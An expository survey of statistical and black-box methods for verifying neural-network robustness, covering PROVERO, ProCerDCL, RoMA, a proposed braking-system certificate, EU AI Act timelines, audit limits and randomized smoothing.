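In 2020, PROVERO's main attraction was that it could handle networks too large for white-box verifiers. Baluta and colleagues ran it on 38 networks. Thirty-three classified MNIST digits and had up to about 90,000 hidden units (neurons between the input and the output). The other five were well-known classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and had between 15 and 50 million hidden units. They tested only images that the network labelled correctly. PROVERO reached a verdict in more than 95% of cases on the digits and more than 98% on the photographs. It took about 30 seconds per digit image on average, with a limit of 600 seconds, and up to 2,000 seconds per photograph.

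However, the regions around the photographs were very small. Their radius was at most 14/255 in L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. VGG16, one of the five networks, takes about 150,000 pixel values. If these run from 0 to 1, a random change of that length typically alters each value by about 0.04 of a step on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. Almost any network would give the same label under noise this faint.

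Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO with ERAN, then a leading white-box verifier. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the digits, its fastest method gave no answer for more than half of the inputs when each pixel could change by more than 0.05. Wherever ERAN proved robustness, PROVERO also accepted. ERAN's task was harder, though, because its proofs exclude every adversarial example in the region, while PROVERO allows a small share of the inputs there to be adversarial.

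Researchers have since tested white-box tools on larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 problems on VGG16 among the year's benchmarks, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per problem. Sampling tools also compete. SobolBox, a 2025 entrant, searches for violations using only queries, and Kaulen and colleagues list its verdicts that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound".

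Access to the weights can also help bound a rate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds parts of the input space that are safe or unsafe and uses their probabilities to compute a guaranteed range for p. The range has no δ because it doesn't depend on random sampling. *BaB-prob* (2025) describes a white-box verifier that decides whether a network has at least a 95% probability of keeping its label under random noise, taking up to 120 seconds per input. It calculates some of the probabilities by sampling, so its verdicts still come with a confidence level.

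### Checking a compiled network against the original

*ProCerDCL*, from October 2026, adapts PROVERO's approach to compiled networks. A compiler rearranges a network's calculations to make it faster. Because computers round numbers at each step, the new order can change the scores slightly and occasionally the label. ProCerDCL sends random inputs to both versions and counts a violation whenever their labels differ. It uses the original network's label in place of the true label, so nobody has to label the inputs, but a mistake that both versions make is not counted as a violation.

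ProCerDCL's guarantee is stricter than PROVERO's. An acceptance means p ≤ θ and a rejection means p > θ + η, and each can be wrong with probability at most δ. If p lies in the gap between θ and θ + η, either verdict counts as an error, and the tool should return "none", its version of "unknown". ProCerDCL replaces PROVERO's series of intervals with a single test, which updates a confidence interval for p after new draws and stops once the whole interval lies on one side of the gap. Because repeated checks would give an ordinary 99% confidence interval many chances to be wrong, ProCerDCL uses intervals that hold at every check simultaneously. If it has not reached a verdict after a fixed number of draws, it stops.

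Both tools searched for the largest radius at which a single network reliably keeps its label, the task for which PROVERO was built. PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as the other tool, partly because the other tool can return "none", while PROVERO must always accept or reject. PROVERO needed 2.3 to 2.4 times as many draws as a variant of the other tool that also had to accept or reject.

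In the main test of compiled networks, with θ at one in 1,000, ProCerDCL accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and returned "none" for 19. It used a median of 13,312 draws, each requiring a run of both networks. This is about three times the 4,600 in the table above, because the test can stop at any time and tolerate a few violations. On smaller regions, where disagreements were rarer, lowering θ from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raised the average from about 12,400 draws to about 129,000. This agrees with the ln(1/δ)/θ formula, in which dividing θ by ten multiplies the number of samples by ten.

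The tool also detected a real compiler bug, which had replaced one method of interpolating between pixels with another. The faulty version changed 52 of 10,000 labels on ordinary test images. ProCerDCL rejected it on all 30 images tried, after a median of about 1,000 draws, and accepted the repaired version on all 30.

The guarantee assumes that a network always gives the same input the same label, but this assumption can fail. The PROVERO paper compared two networks' labels for about 50,000 inputs run in batches of 256 and then one at a time, and found that five labels changed. A certificate therefore applies only to the batch size used in the test, which matters when θ is near one in 10,000.

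### Rates and worst cases

Adversarial examples can be easy to find even when the violation rate is low, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. Suppose a classifier takes images with 150,000 pixel values, and its boundary near x is flat. An attacker can move straight towards the boundary. A random move of length r spreads over all 150,000 dimensions, so it typically moves only r/√150,000, or about r/387, towards or away from the boundary. If the boundary is 0.8% of r away, fewer than one random move in 1,000 will cross it. At 1.6% of r, fewer than one in a billion will. Lowering θ from one in a thousand to one in a billion would thus take a million times as many samples, but would only guarantee that the nearest adversarial example is about twice as far away.

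*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a similar result for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, which could withstand random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that for linear classifiers this ratio grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

Real networks show the same gap. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a ResNet trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. The network kept the right label on 97.64% of random inputs within an L∞ distance of 8/255 of correctly labelled images. For about 90% of the images, the estimated violation rate was 1% or less. Yet a PGD attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero. A second network, trained on adversarial examples, kept the right label on 99.63% of random inputs, but its accuracy fell from 84% without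 an attack to 46% under the strongest attack.

Baluta and colleagues found that the rate of label changes among nearby inputs is related to the worst case, though they accept that the two differ. For each image, they compared the largest radius that PROVERO would accept with the smallest change that an attack needed. The average correlation was 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for another attack, so they propose this radius as a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack. *ProCerDCL* later reported weaker correlations with a different attack, averaging about 0.55 over 24 combinations of network and dataset, and between −0.07 and 0.20 for two ResNets on ImageNet. A search in that study could involve 22 to 32 tests, each with a 1% chance of error, so the guaranteed confidence in the resulting radius was only 68% to 78%.

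A low violation rate also doesn't show whether the label is right, so PROVERO would accept every label from the classifier that always returns "cat". The experiments avoid this problem by using only images with known, correct labels. Zhang and colleagues also leave out mislabelled images when they measure rates, because they think a "robustly wrong" network isn't robust in any useful sense. Users can't select inputs this way in ordinary use, because they don't know the correct labels.

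The same mathematics could bound the classifier's ordinary error rate, but someone would have to find the true label of every sample, and even a bound of one in a thousand would require about 4,600 samples. The bound would still not establish whether any single label is correct.

There is still a good case for measuring rates. When inputs vary only by chance, as with sensor noise, the harm depends on how often the network fails. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, and that a large network for a self-driving car will almost certainly have some violations. An exact verifier would report only that the property fails, whether the violations fill half the region or a billionth of it, and a manufacturer deciding whether to use the network needs to know which. Webb and colleagues add that the distance to the nearest violation may matter more when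 there is a capable adversary. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, makes the same distinction, with rates for safety and reliability and worst cases for security.

This defence depends on drawing the random inputs from a realistic distribution. *Bounding the Black Box* calls dependence on the sampling method the main weakness of statistical verification. When Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.08 per pixel, the ordinary ResNet kept the right label on 76% of inputs with uniform noise but only 62% with Gaussian noise. Both kinds of noise also differ from many physical faults. A scratched lens, for example, alters neighbouring pixels together, which independent noise almost never does.

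Even with realistic noise, PROVERO's bound applies only to the inputs near one given input. To get a failure rate for a whole system, engineers would have to average the local failure rates over the inputs the system will receive, then account for backup systems and human supervision. Zhao says that how to do this rigorously is an open research question.

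## A proposed certificate for an automatic braking system

PROVERO lets its user choose the threshold. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose that a public authority should set and publish the threshold, and that a system should go into use only if it passes a black-box test against it. They wrote in early 2026 that the main AI laws and frameworks require acceptable risk without giving a number for it or a way to measure it. They model their proposal on aviation, where experts arrived at the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour through decades of deliberation.

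To certify the system, the authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, θ, and an input domain, the range of disturbances under which the system must keep working. Levy and Perl compare choosing θ to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in return for mobility. Engineers cannot derive θ from the network itself. The developer would then use queries to compute an upper bound on the failure probability, and the system would pass if the bound were no higher than θ. Anyone with query access could repeat the test with the same settings to confirm or overturn the result. The system would need a new test after a material update or a change in where people use it.

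### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects a pedestrian. They set θ at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divide it among three kinds of disturbance:

- glare from the sun or from headlights, which is frequent but brief;
- scratches on the lens, which are rarer but more likely to cause a failure;
- thermal noise from an ageing sensor, which is always present.

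The weighted sum of the failure probabilities must stay within the budget:

ω₁p₁ + ω₂p₂ + ω₃p₃ ≤ θ

p is the probability of failure under a disturbance, and ω is how often the disturbance occurs. Levy and Perl give ω only for thermal noise, where it is 1. Suppose that glare is present 1% of the time and scratches 0.1%, and that each disturbance gets a third of the budget. The failure probability could then be at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ under glare, 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ with scratches and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ under thermal noise. The sum omits failures that occur only when two disturbances are present at once, such as glare on a scratched lens.

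Levy and Perl describe this example but did not test it. They name no network and report no failure rate, although they write in their conclusion that the procedure "produces a concrete, auditable certificate". They leave a trial on a real system to future work. They also do not convert the hourly limit into a limit per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if one misread image were enough to cause a failure, the limit per image would be below 10⁻¹⁴. A real system would probably combine several images before deciding, which would relax this limit.

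### How RoMA turns scores into a probability

The second stage relies on two existing tools. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, start from the problem that failures near an input may be too rare to count. They therefore measure how close each neighbour comes to a failure and extrapolate:

1. Draw n random inputs from the perturbation region around x. In their experiments, n is 1,000.
2. Submit each one and record h, the highest score of any label other than the one the network gave x.
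3. Use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the values of h could have come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they fail the test, replace each h by (h^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln h if λ is 0. This is the Box–Cox transformation, and software picks the λ that makes the values look most nearly normal. Test again, and return no result if they still fail.
5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation, and read off the normal curve the probability that h exceeds a threshold τ.

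Unlike DEM and PROVERO, RoMA needs the network's scores as well as its labels.

In one worked example, the values of h have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and τ is 0.6. The threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so Levy and Katz obtain a failure probability of about 4% and a robustness score of 95.91%. But the scores for all labels sum to one, so the classifier chooses another label whenever h exceeds 0.5. On the fitted curve, this happens for about 49% of the neighbours. RoMA does not count most of these changes as failures because the winning score is below 0.6. Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is that low, but an emergency brake is meant for moments when the driver has no time to act on a warning.

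Levy and Katz tested RoMA on a VGG16 network and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Before the transformation, the values of h looked normally distributed for only 1,282 images. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90.48% in another. In the second experiment, which took 37 minutes, the average failure probability differed widely between classes. It was 2.888% for cats and 0.610% for trucks. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could set separate requirements for each class, for example a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs.

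### From one image to a whole class

RoMA scores a network's robustness around a single image, but a certificate has to cover all the pedestrians a car may meet. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) draws a sample of images from a class, runs RoMA on those that the network labels correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average is likely to be from the true average for the class.

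They tried it on a DenseNet, another well-known design, that labelled 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With 100 images per class, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. They expected a high score for airplanes because they had chosen only photographs of the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the training data. A certificate would likewise depend on who picks the images.

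The error bound is weaker than it looks. Levy and colleagues calculated that, for every class, the chance of an error larger than 5 percentage points was below 0.16%. Hoeffding's inequality requires a known minimum and maximum score. With 100 images and scores that can range from 0% to 100%, it guarantees only that the chance of the true average being more than 5 points below the measured one is at most 61%. Levy and colleagues reached the much smaller figure by assuming that scores lie within five standard deviations of the mean, as almost all values on a normal curve do. But robustness scores aren't normally distributed. In Levy and Katz's experiment, the airplane scores had a mean of 99.143% and a standard deviation of 5.18 points, so the highest possible score, 100%, was only a sixth of a standard deviation above the mean.

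A margin of 5 percentage points is also 50 million times as large as 10⁻⁹. Without the extra assumption, reducing the margin to 10⁻⁹ would again take 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, and each sample is now an image that needs its own RoMA run. Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate the required number of samples in advance, but they do not give it.

The choice to score only correctly labelled images matters even more. In the braking example, the test would start from images in which the network has already detected the pedestrian. A network that missed one pedestrian in a hundred in clear, undisturbed images could still receive a certificate for a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, because the average excludes those misses.

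### Comparisons with exact answers

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy and colleagues compared RoMA on 12 networks with Exact Count, a white-box algorithm that keeps dividing the input space until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six of them, all small artificial networks with violation rates between 10.6% and 95.35%. On those six, RoMA's estimates were off by 0.06 to 1.00 percentage points, and the two largest errors were underestimates. RoMA took about eight minutes per network. Exact Count was faster on two of the six and took up to about an hour on the others.

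Five of the remaining networks came from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system whose networks have about 300 neurons each. RoMA took 10 to 16 minutes on each and estimated violation rates of 0.8% to 2.8%. Exact Count did not finish on any of them, so nobody knows how accurate these estimates are. Levy and Perl's summary reads as if the agreement to within 1% included the ACAS Xu networks.

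The agreement is also little evidence of accuracy on rare failures. When the true rate is 10% or more, counting violations among a few thousand random inputs is about as accurate as RoMA and doesn't require fitting a curve. An error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

RoMA's estimates were close to the exact scores even in a case where the normality test failed. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of a language model that classifies film reviews by changing single characters to imitate typing errors. From 500 sentences with 500 variants each, they estimated robustness scores of 94.44% and 93.94%. They then ran every possible single-character change on all 1,821 test sentences and got 94.61% and 93.84%, so the larger error was 0.17 percentage points. But these scores are averages, with failure rates of about 6%, and a sample this large can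 estimate such averages well whatever the shape of the distribution. Levy and Perl accept that without normality such a result cannot support a formal certificate.

### The curve beyond the data

On a normal curve, values more than six standard deviations above the mean have a probability of about 10⁻⁹. In a sample of 1,000, the highest value is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A certificate for 10⁻⁹ would therefore depend on the shape of the curve in a range where the sample has no data.

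Even if the values were exactly normal, a sample of 1,000 would give only approximate values for the mean and standard deviation. With a true failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the estimate could easily fall between 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 × 10⁻⁹. RoMA returns a single number without this margin of error.

A small error in the assumed shape does much more damage. The table below compares a normal curve to a Student's t curve with 30 degrees of freedom, a standard alternative that is also bell-shaped but has slightly heavier tails. The t curve is scaled to the same standard deviation.

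| Standard deviations above the mean | Share of values beyond, normal curve | Share of values beyond, t curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 in 1,000 | 24 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 2.1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 390 in a billion |

In a sample of 1,000 values, the average number past two standard deviations differs by less than one between the two curves, and the same is true at three, so a normality test would usually pass both. Yet their failure probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 400. Levy and Katz write that the Anderson–Darling test guarantees soundness because it stops the algorithm from treating a non-normal distribution as normal. They apply the test strictly, rejecting about 15% of samples that really are normal, but a pass only means that the sample contained no clear evidence against a normal distribution.

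The true distribution may also include a small pocket of inputs where the network is confidently wrong, which a smooth curve would not reveal. Suppose one neighbour in a million falls in such a pocket. A sample of 1,000 will miss it 99.9% of the time, and a curve fitted to the other values could then imply a rate of 10⁻⁹ when the true rate is a thousand times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge this danger, writing that such pockets are common in large networks and that missing one would falsely certify an unsafe system.

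Counting avoids the problem but is slow when the bound is very small. Levy and Katz's 37-minute experiment ran about 10 million queries on a network with very small inputs. At that speed, the 4.6 billion queries needed for a bound of 10⁻⁹ would take about 12 days for a single image. A bound of one in a million would take about 17 minutes. A regulator could therefore keep the two-stage scheme, set a less strict θ and use counting in the second stage. Levy and Perl leave methods that don't assume a particular distribution to future work.

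### Fallbacks when the test gives no answer

Levy and Perl offer two ways forward when the values fail the normality test. One is to narrow the input domain until the values pass, and to state which conditions the certificate leaves out. For the language model, this could mean testing replacements with similar words instead of typing errors. Even then, 18% to 25% of sentences failed the normality test. Narrowing also undermines the first stage, where the authority chooses the domain based on the conditions users will face. If a developer can keep trying domains until one passes, some will pass by luck.

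The other fallback is exact counting, which makes no assumption about the distribution. Levy and Perl concede that it is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Exact counting also requires the network's weights, so the certificate would no longer be black-box.

Levy and Katz found that the transformation also failed often when the perturbation region was very small or very large. They suspect that the values hardly vary in a very small region and spread almost evenly in a very large one. They conclude that medium-sized regions are the relevant ones, but the perturbations a car meets on the road may not fall within such regions. They also suggest using a larger sample when the test fails. This may help if the failure was due to chance, but a larger sample makes a real departure from normality easier to detect.

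Even when the test works, a certificate covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks, and it no longer holds if conditions move outside the tested domain. Levy and Perl therefore want a monitor in the car that recognises when this happens, for example in extreme weather, and starts a manoeuvre to minimise the risk. They also admit that industry has not yet adopted either tool.

### What European rules require

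Levy and Perl designed the certificate partly to meet the EU AI Act, which they described as moving into full enforcement. The EU has since postponed the relevant parts. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

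The Act already contains something like Levy and Perl's first stage. Article 9(8), reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. However, it lets the provider choose the thresholds, whereas Levy and Perl want a public authority to set them.

Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, which Levy and Perl want the certificate to satisfy, would not apply directly to the braking system in their example. The Act divides regulated products into two groups, and cars and civil aircraft are in the second, Section B of Annex I. Only a few articles apply to high-risk AI in this group, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Carmakers follow vehicle safety law instead, and the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into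 account when it adopts new rules under that law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules.

Aviation similarly has no agreed way to show that a neural network stays within its share of the 10⁻⁹ limit, because the European aviation agency's AI rules and the industry standard are both unfinished.

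### Whether an auditor needs more than queries

Levy and Perl consider black-box testing a strength. Outsiders could certify a proprietary system without seeing its weights, and a regulator that lacks the expertise to examine a network's internals could retest the system after each update.

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues take the opposite view in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input do the most damage, as PGD does. Many query-only attacks estimate those changes less efficiently, or reuse an attack that worked on another network. Casper and colleagues add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The claim is right about worst cases but too strong for failure rates, which PROVERO can bound using only independent random draws.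 RoMA does make a further assumption by using a normal curve.

They also dispute that secrecy forces auditors to rely on queries. A developer could let auditors run their own programs on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Auditors could also work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or be legally bound to confidentiality, as financial auditors are. For the braking certificate, which concerns random disturbances, access to the weights would help less than it would in a search for attacks. But it would let a regulator check that the network it tested is the one in the cars.

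An auditor who can only query a system cannot assume that the provider gives auditors the same answers as users. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which considers black-box access the minimum for a useful audit, describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the answers are the same. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that cheating can be undetectable when the provider controls the auditor's only source of answers. In their setting, the auditor checks whether a system accepts people from two groups at similar rates. If the real model passes, the provider answers honestly. If it fails, the provider answers from a substitute model that passes. The auditor sees acceptable answers in both cases, and asking more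 questions doesn't help.

A provider may need very few false answers to deceive an auditor. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that in an audit of 400 people in two equal groups, a provider can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. If the auditor secretly knew the true answers to 20 of the 400 questions, the chance of noticing either change would be under 10%. They also cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

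Both groups propose remedies. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare the provider's answers with an independent source, such as the results that ordinary users see. In a test on census data, 127 such comparisons out of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. The auditor has to know how often the two sources would disagree if the provider were honest, and must not rely on the provider for that figure. Godinot and colleagues make the provider answer a much larger set of questions and use cryptography to hide which answers the auditor reads, so the provider has to falsify many more answers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that such defences depend on the auditor being trustworthy, and examines what happens when an auditor colludes with the provider.

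All of this work concerns fairness audits, but RoMA's queries would be especially easy to recognise because they are 1,000 slightly different copies of the same image. A manufacturer could answer them with a more stable network than the one it sells. A regulator could prevent this by testing a braking unit taken from a car on sale. But such a unit may only signal whether to brake, and RoMA requires the network's scores, so the regulator would still depend on the manufacturer for a trustworthy way to read them.

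## Randomized smoothing: a proof that needs only queries

PROVERO can bound how often a random change alters a label, but a low rate does not rule out adversarial examples. Randomized smoothing turns such a rate into a guarantee about every input in a region, still using only queries, by replacing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and define a new one, g. Its label for x is the one that f gives most often to copies of x with random noise added:

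g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The last part means that each pixel value gets independent noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smoothing returns the most common label among these random neighbours of x, without using f's label for x itself. DEM also uses the labels of random neighbours, but to assess the label that f gave x.

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label among the noisy copies, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

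R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because the variable is below 2.33 about 99% of the time. Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same construction.

### Why the weights do not matter

The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels, A and B. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the cloud moves with it and keeps its shape. The verifier knows only that f gives label A to a share p_A of the original cloud. The attacker changes g's label if f gives A to less than half of the moved cloud.

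The worst possible f would give A to points that are common in the first cloud but rare in the second. How common a point is in one cloud relative to the other depends only on how far it lies along the attacker's direction. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. For A's share of the first cloud to be p_A, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The centre of the second cloud is closer to the boundary by r, so A's share there is

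Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

The classifier with a flat boundary gives A to more than half of the second cloud as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B is 1 − p_A. Any other f with the same p_A, however irregular, gives A to at least as much of that cloud. The argument never uses the weights, so it holds for every network, and even for a classifier that answers at random. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, because the classifier with a flat boundary would be a counterexample. For a real network, the true radius may be larger.

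The Lipschitz bound, under which a label cannot change within a distance of m/(2L), gives the same result. Queries alone cannot establish L for an ordinary network, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that smoothing gives an L for any f. If each label's score is Φ⁻¹ of its probability under noise, no score can change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. Setting L = 1/σ and m = Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) makes m/(2L) equal to R.

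### From noisy copies to a certificate

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Label 100 noisy copies of x, and take the most common label, A, as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 fresh copies, and count how many receive A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a probability α of being too high. They set α to 0.001 and use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard one for proportions.
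4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The count needs fresh copies because A was the most common label among the first 100 partly by luck. The last step treats all the other labels as a single runner-up, which can make the radius much smaller. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.6, and no other label has a probability above 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.47 and the simplified one gives 0.13.

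The error probability α holds even if an attacker chooses the input, provided the attacker does not know the noise in advance. The verifier therefore has to draw new noise for every input.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 copies receive label A. If the true probability of label A were p, the probability of this result would be p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.001 when p is 0.99993. The lower bound on p_A is therefore 0.99993, so Φ⁻¹(0.99993) = 3.81 and R = 1.91. If about 900 of the copies receive other labels, the lower bound is 0.99 and R is 1.16.

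The table shows how the radius grows with the number of copies, again with σ at 0.5 and α at 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 1% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 | 1.16 |

Even when the classifier gives every copy the same label, going from 100,000 copies to a million adds only 0.27 to the radius. A radius of 3 would take about 7 billion copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for 100,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph, and at that rate 7 billion would take about three months. If 1% of the copies get a different label, the radius cannot exceed 1.16, however many copies are used.

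A user who wants g's label but not a certified radius needs far fewer queries. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common by changing images, within their certified radii, so that the vote is almost tied.

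### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it with a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs. At the time, no other method could certify classifiers on full-size ImageNet images. An L2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

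Later work made the base classifier better at recognising noisy images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to represent an image the same way at different noise levels, then teaches it the labels. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) removes the noise before classifying, and reports the highest certified accuracies in the table below. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image.

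| | σ | Noisy copies | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 to 1.0 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.25 to 1.0 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 or 1.0 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.5 or 1.0, by image | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | not reported |

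Lei and colleagues used 500 test images. Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 100, so each of their figures could easily be off by nine percentage points.

In the first three rows, the best σ differs from one radius to another, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. A small σ cannot certify large radii. With σ at 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.95, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. A large σ hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

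Sun and colleagues try to avoid this choice. They use a second smoothed classifier to select σ for each image and prove that the theorem still holds wherever the selected σ stays the same around the image. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the label and for the selected σ. Their method took about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a comparison model with σ fixed at 0.5 did better than their method at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, certifying 64.4% of images at 0.5. With 10,000 copies, that model can certify a radius of at most 1.60, so it certified nothing at 2.0, but another model with σ fixed at 1.0 certified 24% at that radius.

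### Noise and denoising

The theorem covers any f, but g is useful only if f can classify very noisy images correctly. When σ is 0.5, the noise typically changes a pixel value by half the range from black to white. For a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, the noise typically has an L2 length of about 194, roughly 100 times the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies.

Networks trained only on clean images classify noisy images poorly. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a network smoothed with σ = 0.5 labeled 0.4% of ImageNet images correctly when trained on clean images, compared with 56.5% when trained with noise. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks with noise for this reason, but a verifier with only black-box access cannot retrain the network. Even after such training, accuracy without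 any attack fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

One response is to remove the noise before classifying. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, usually in many small steps, but this method uses a single step, which is faster and lets fewer errors accumulate. The denoiser and classifier together form another base classifier, so the theorem applies to the pair. Neither needs retraining, so a verifier can use the approach on a classifier it can only query.

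With an unmodified classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 62% at a radius of 0.5 and 30% at 2.0. Their higher figures in the table required further training. The denoiser never estimates the noise exactly, and its error remains in the image. On CIFAR-10, they found that denoised images moved further from the originals as σ increased, so the classifier's inputs differed from the images it was trained on. They therefore searched for noise that caused the classifier to make errors after denoising, and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

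Denoising every copy also takes time. Lei and colleagues found that Carlini and colleagues' method took 3 minutes 52 seconds to process 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image. Their own method, a single network with no separate denoiser, processed 100,000 copies in 1 minute 41 seconds.

Lin and colleagues avoid both noise training and most of the queries. They use the network's weights and gradients to approximate how its scores would vary under noise, then sample from the approximation. They report 58.2% at a radius of 0.5, in 10.8 seconds per image. But the method requires white-box access, and its confidence bound applies to the approximation, so it does not give a lower bound on the p_A in the theorem.

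### Fewer queries

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at Cohen and colleagues' speed would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. If the user only needs to know whether R reaches a fixed value, the verifier can often stop early. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes a procedure that labels a small batch of copies, then certifies the radius, gives up or draws a larger batch. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence bounds that, like ProCerDCL's, hold at every check. On CIFAR-10, its method needed an average of 531 copies per image to decide whether it could certify a radius of 0.5, and about 2,100 for a radius of 2.

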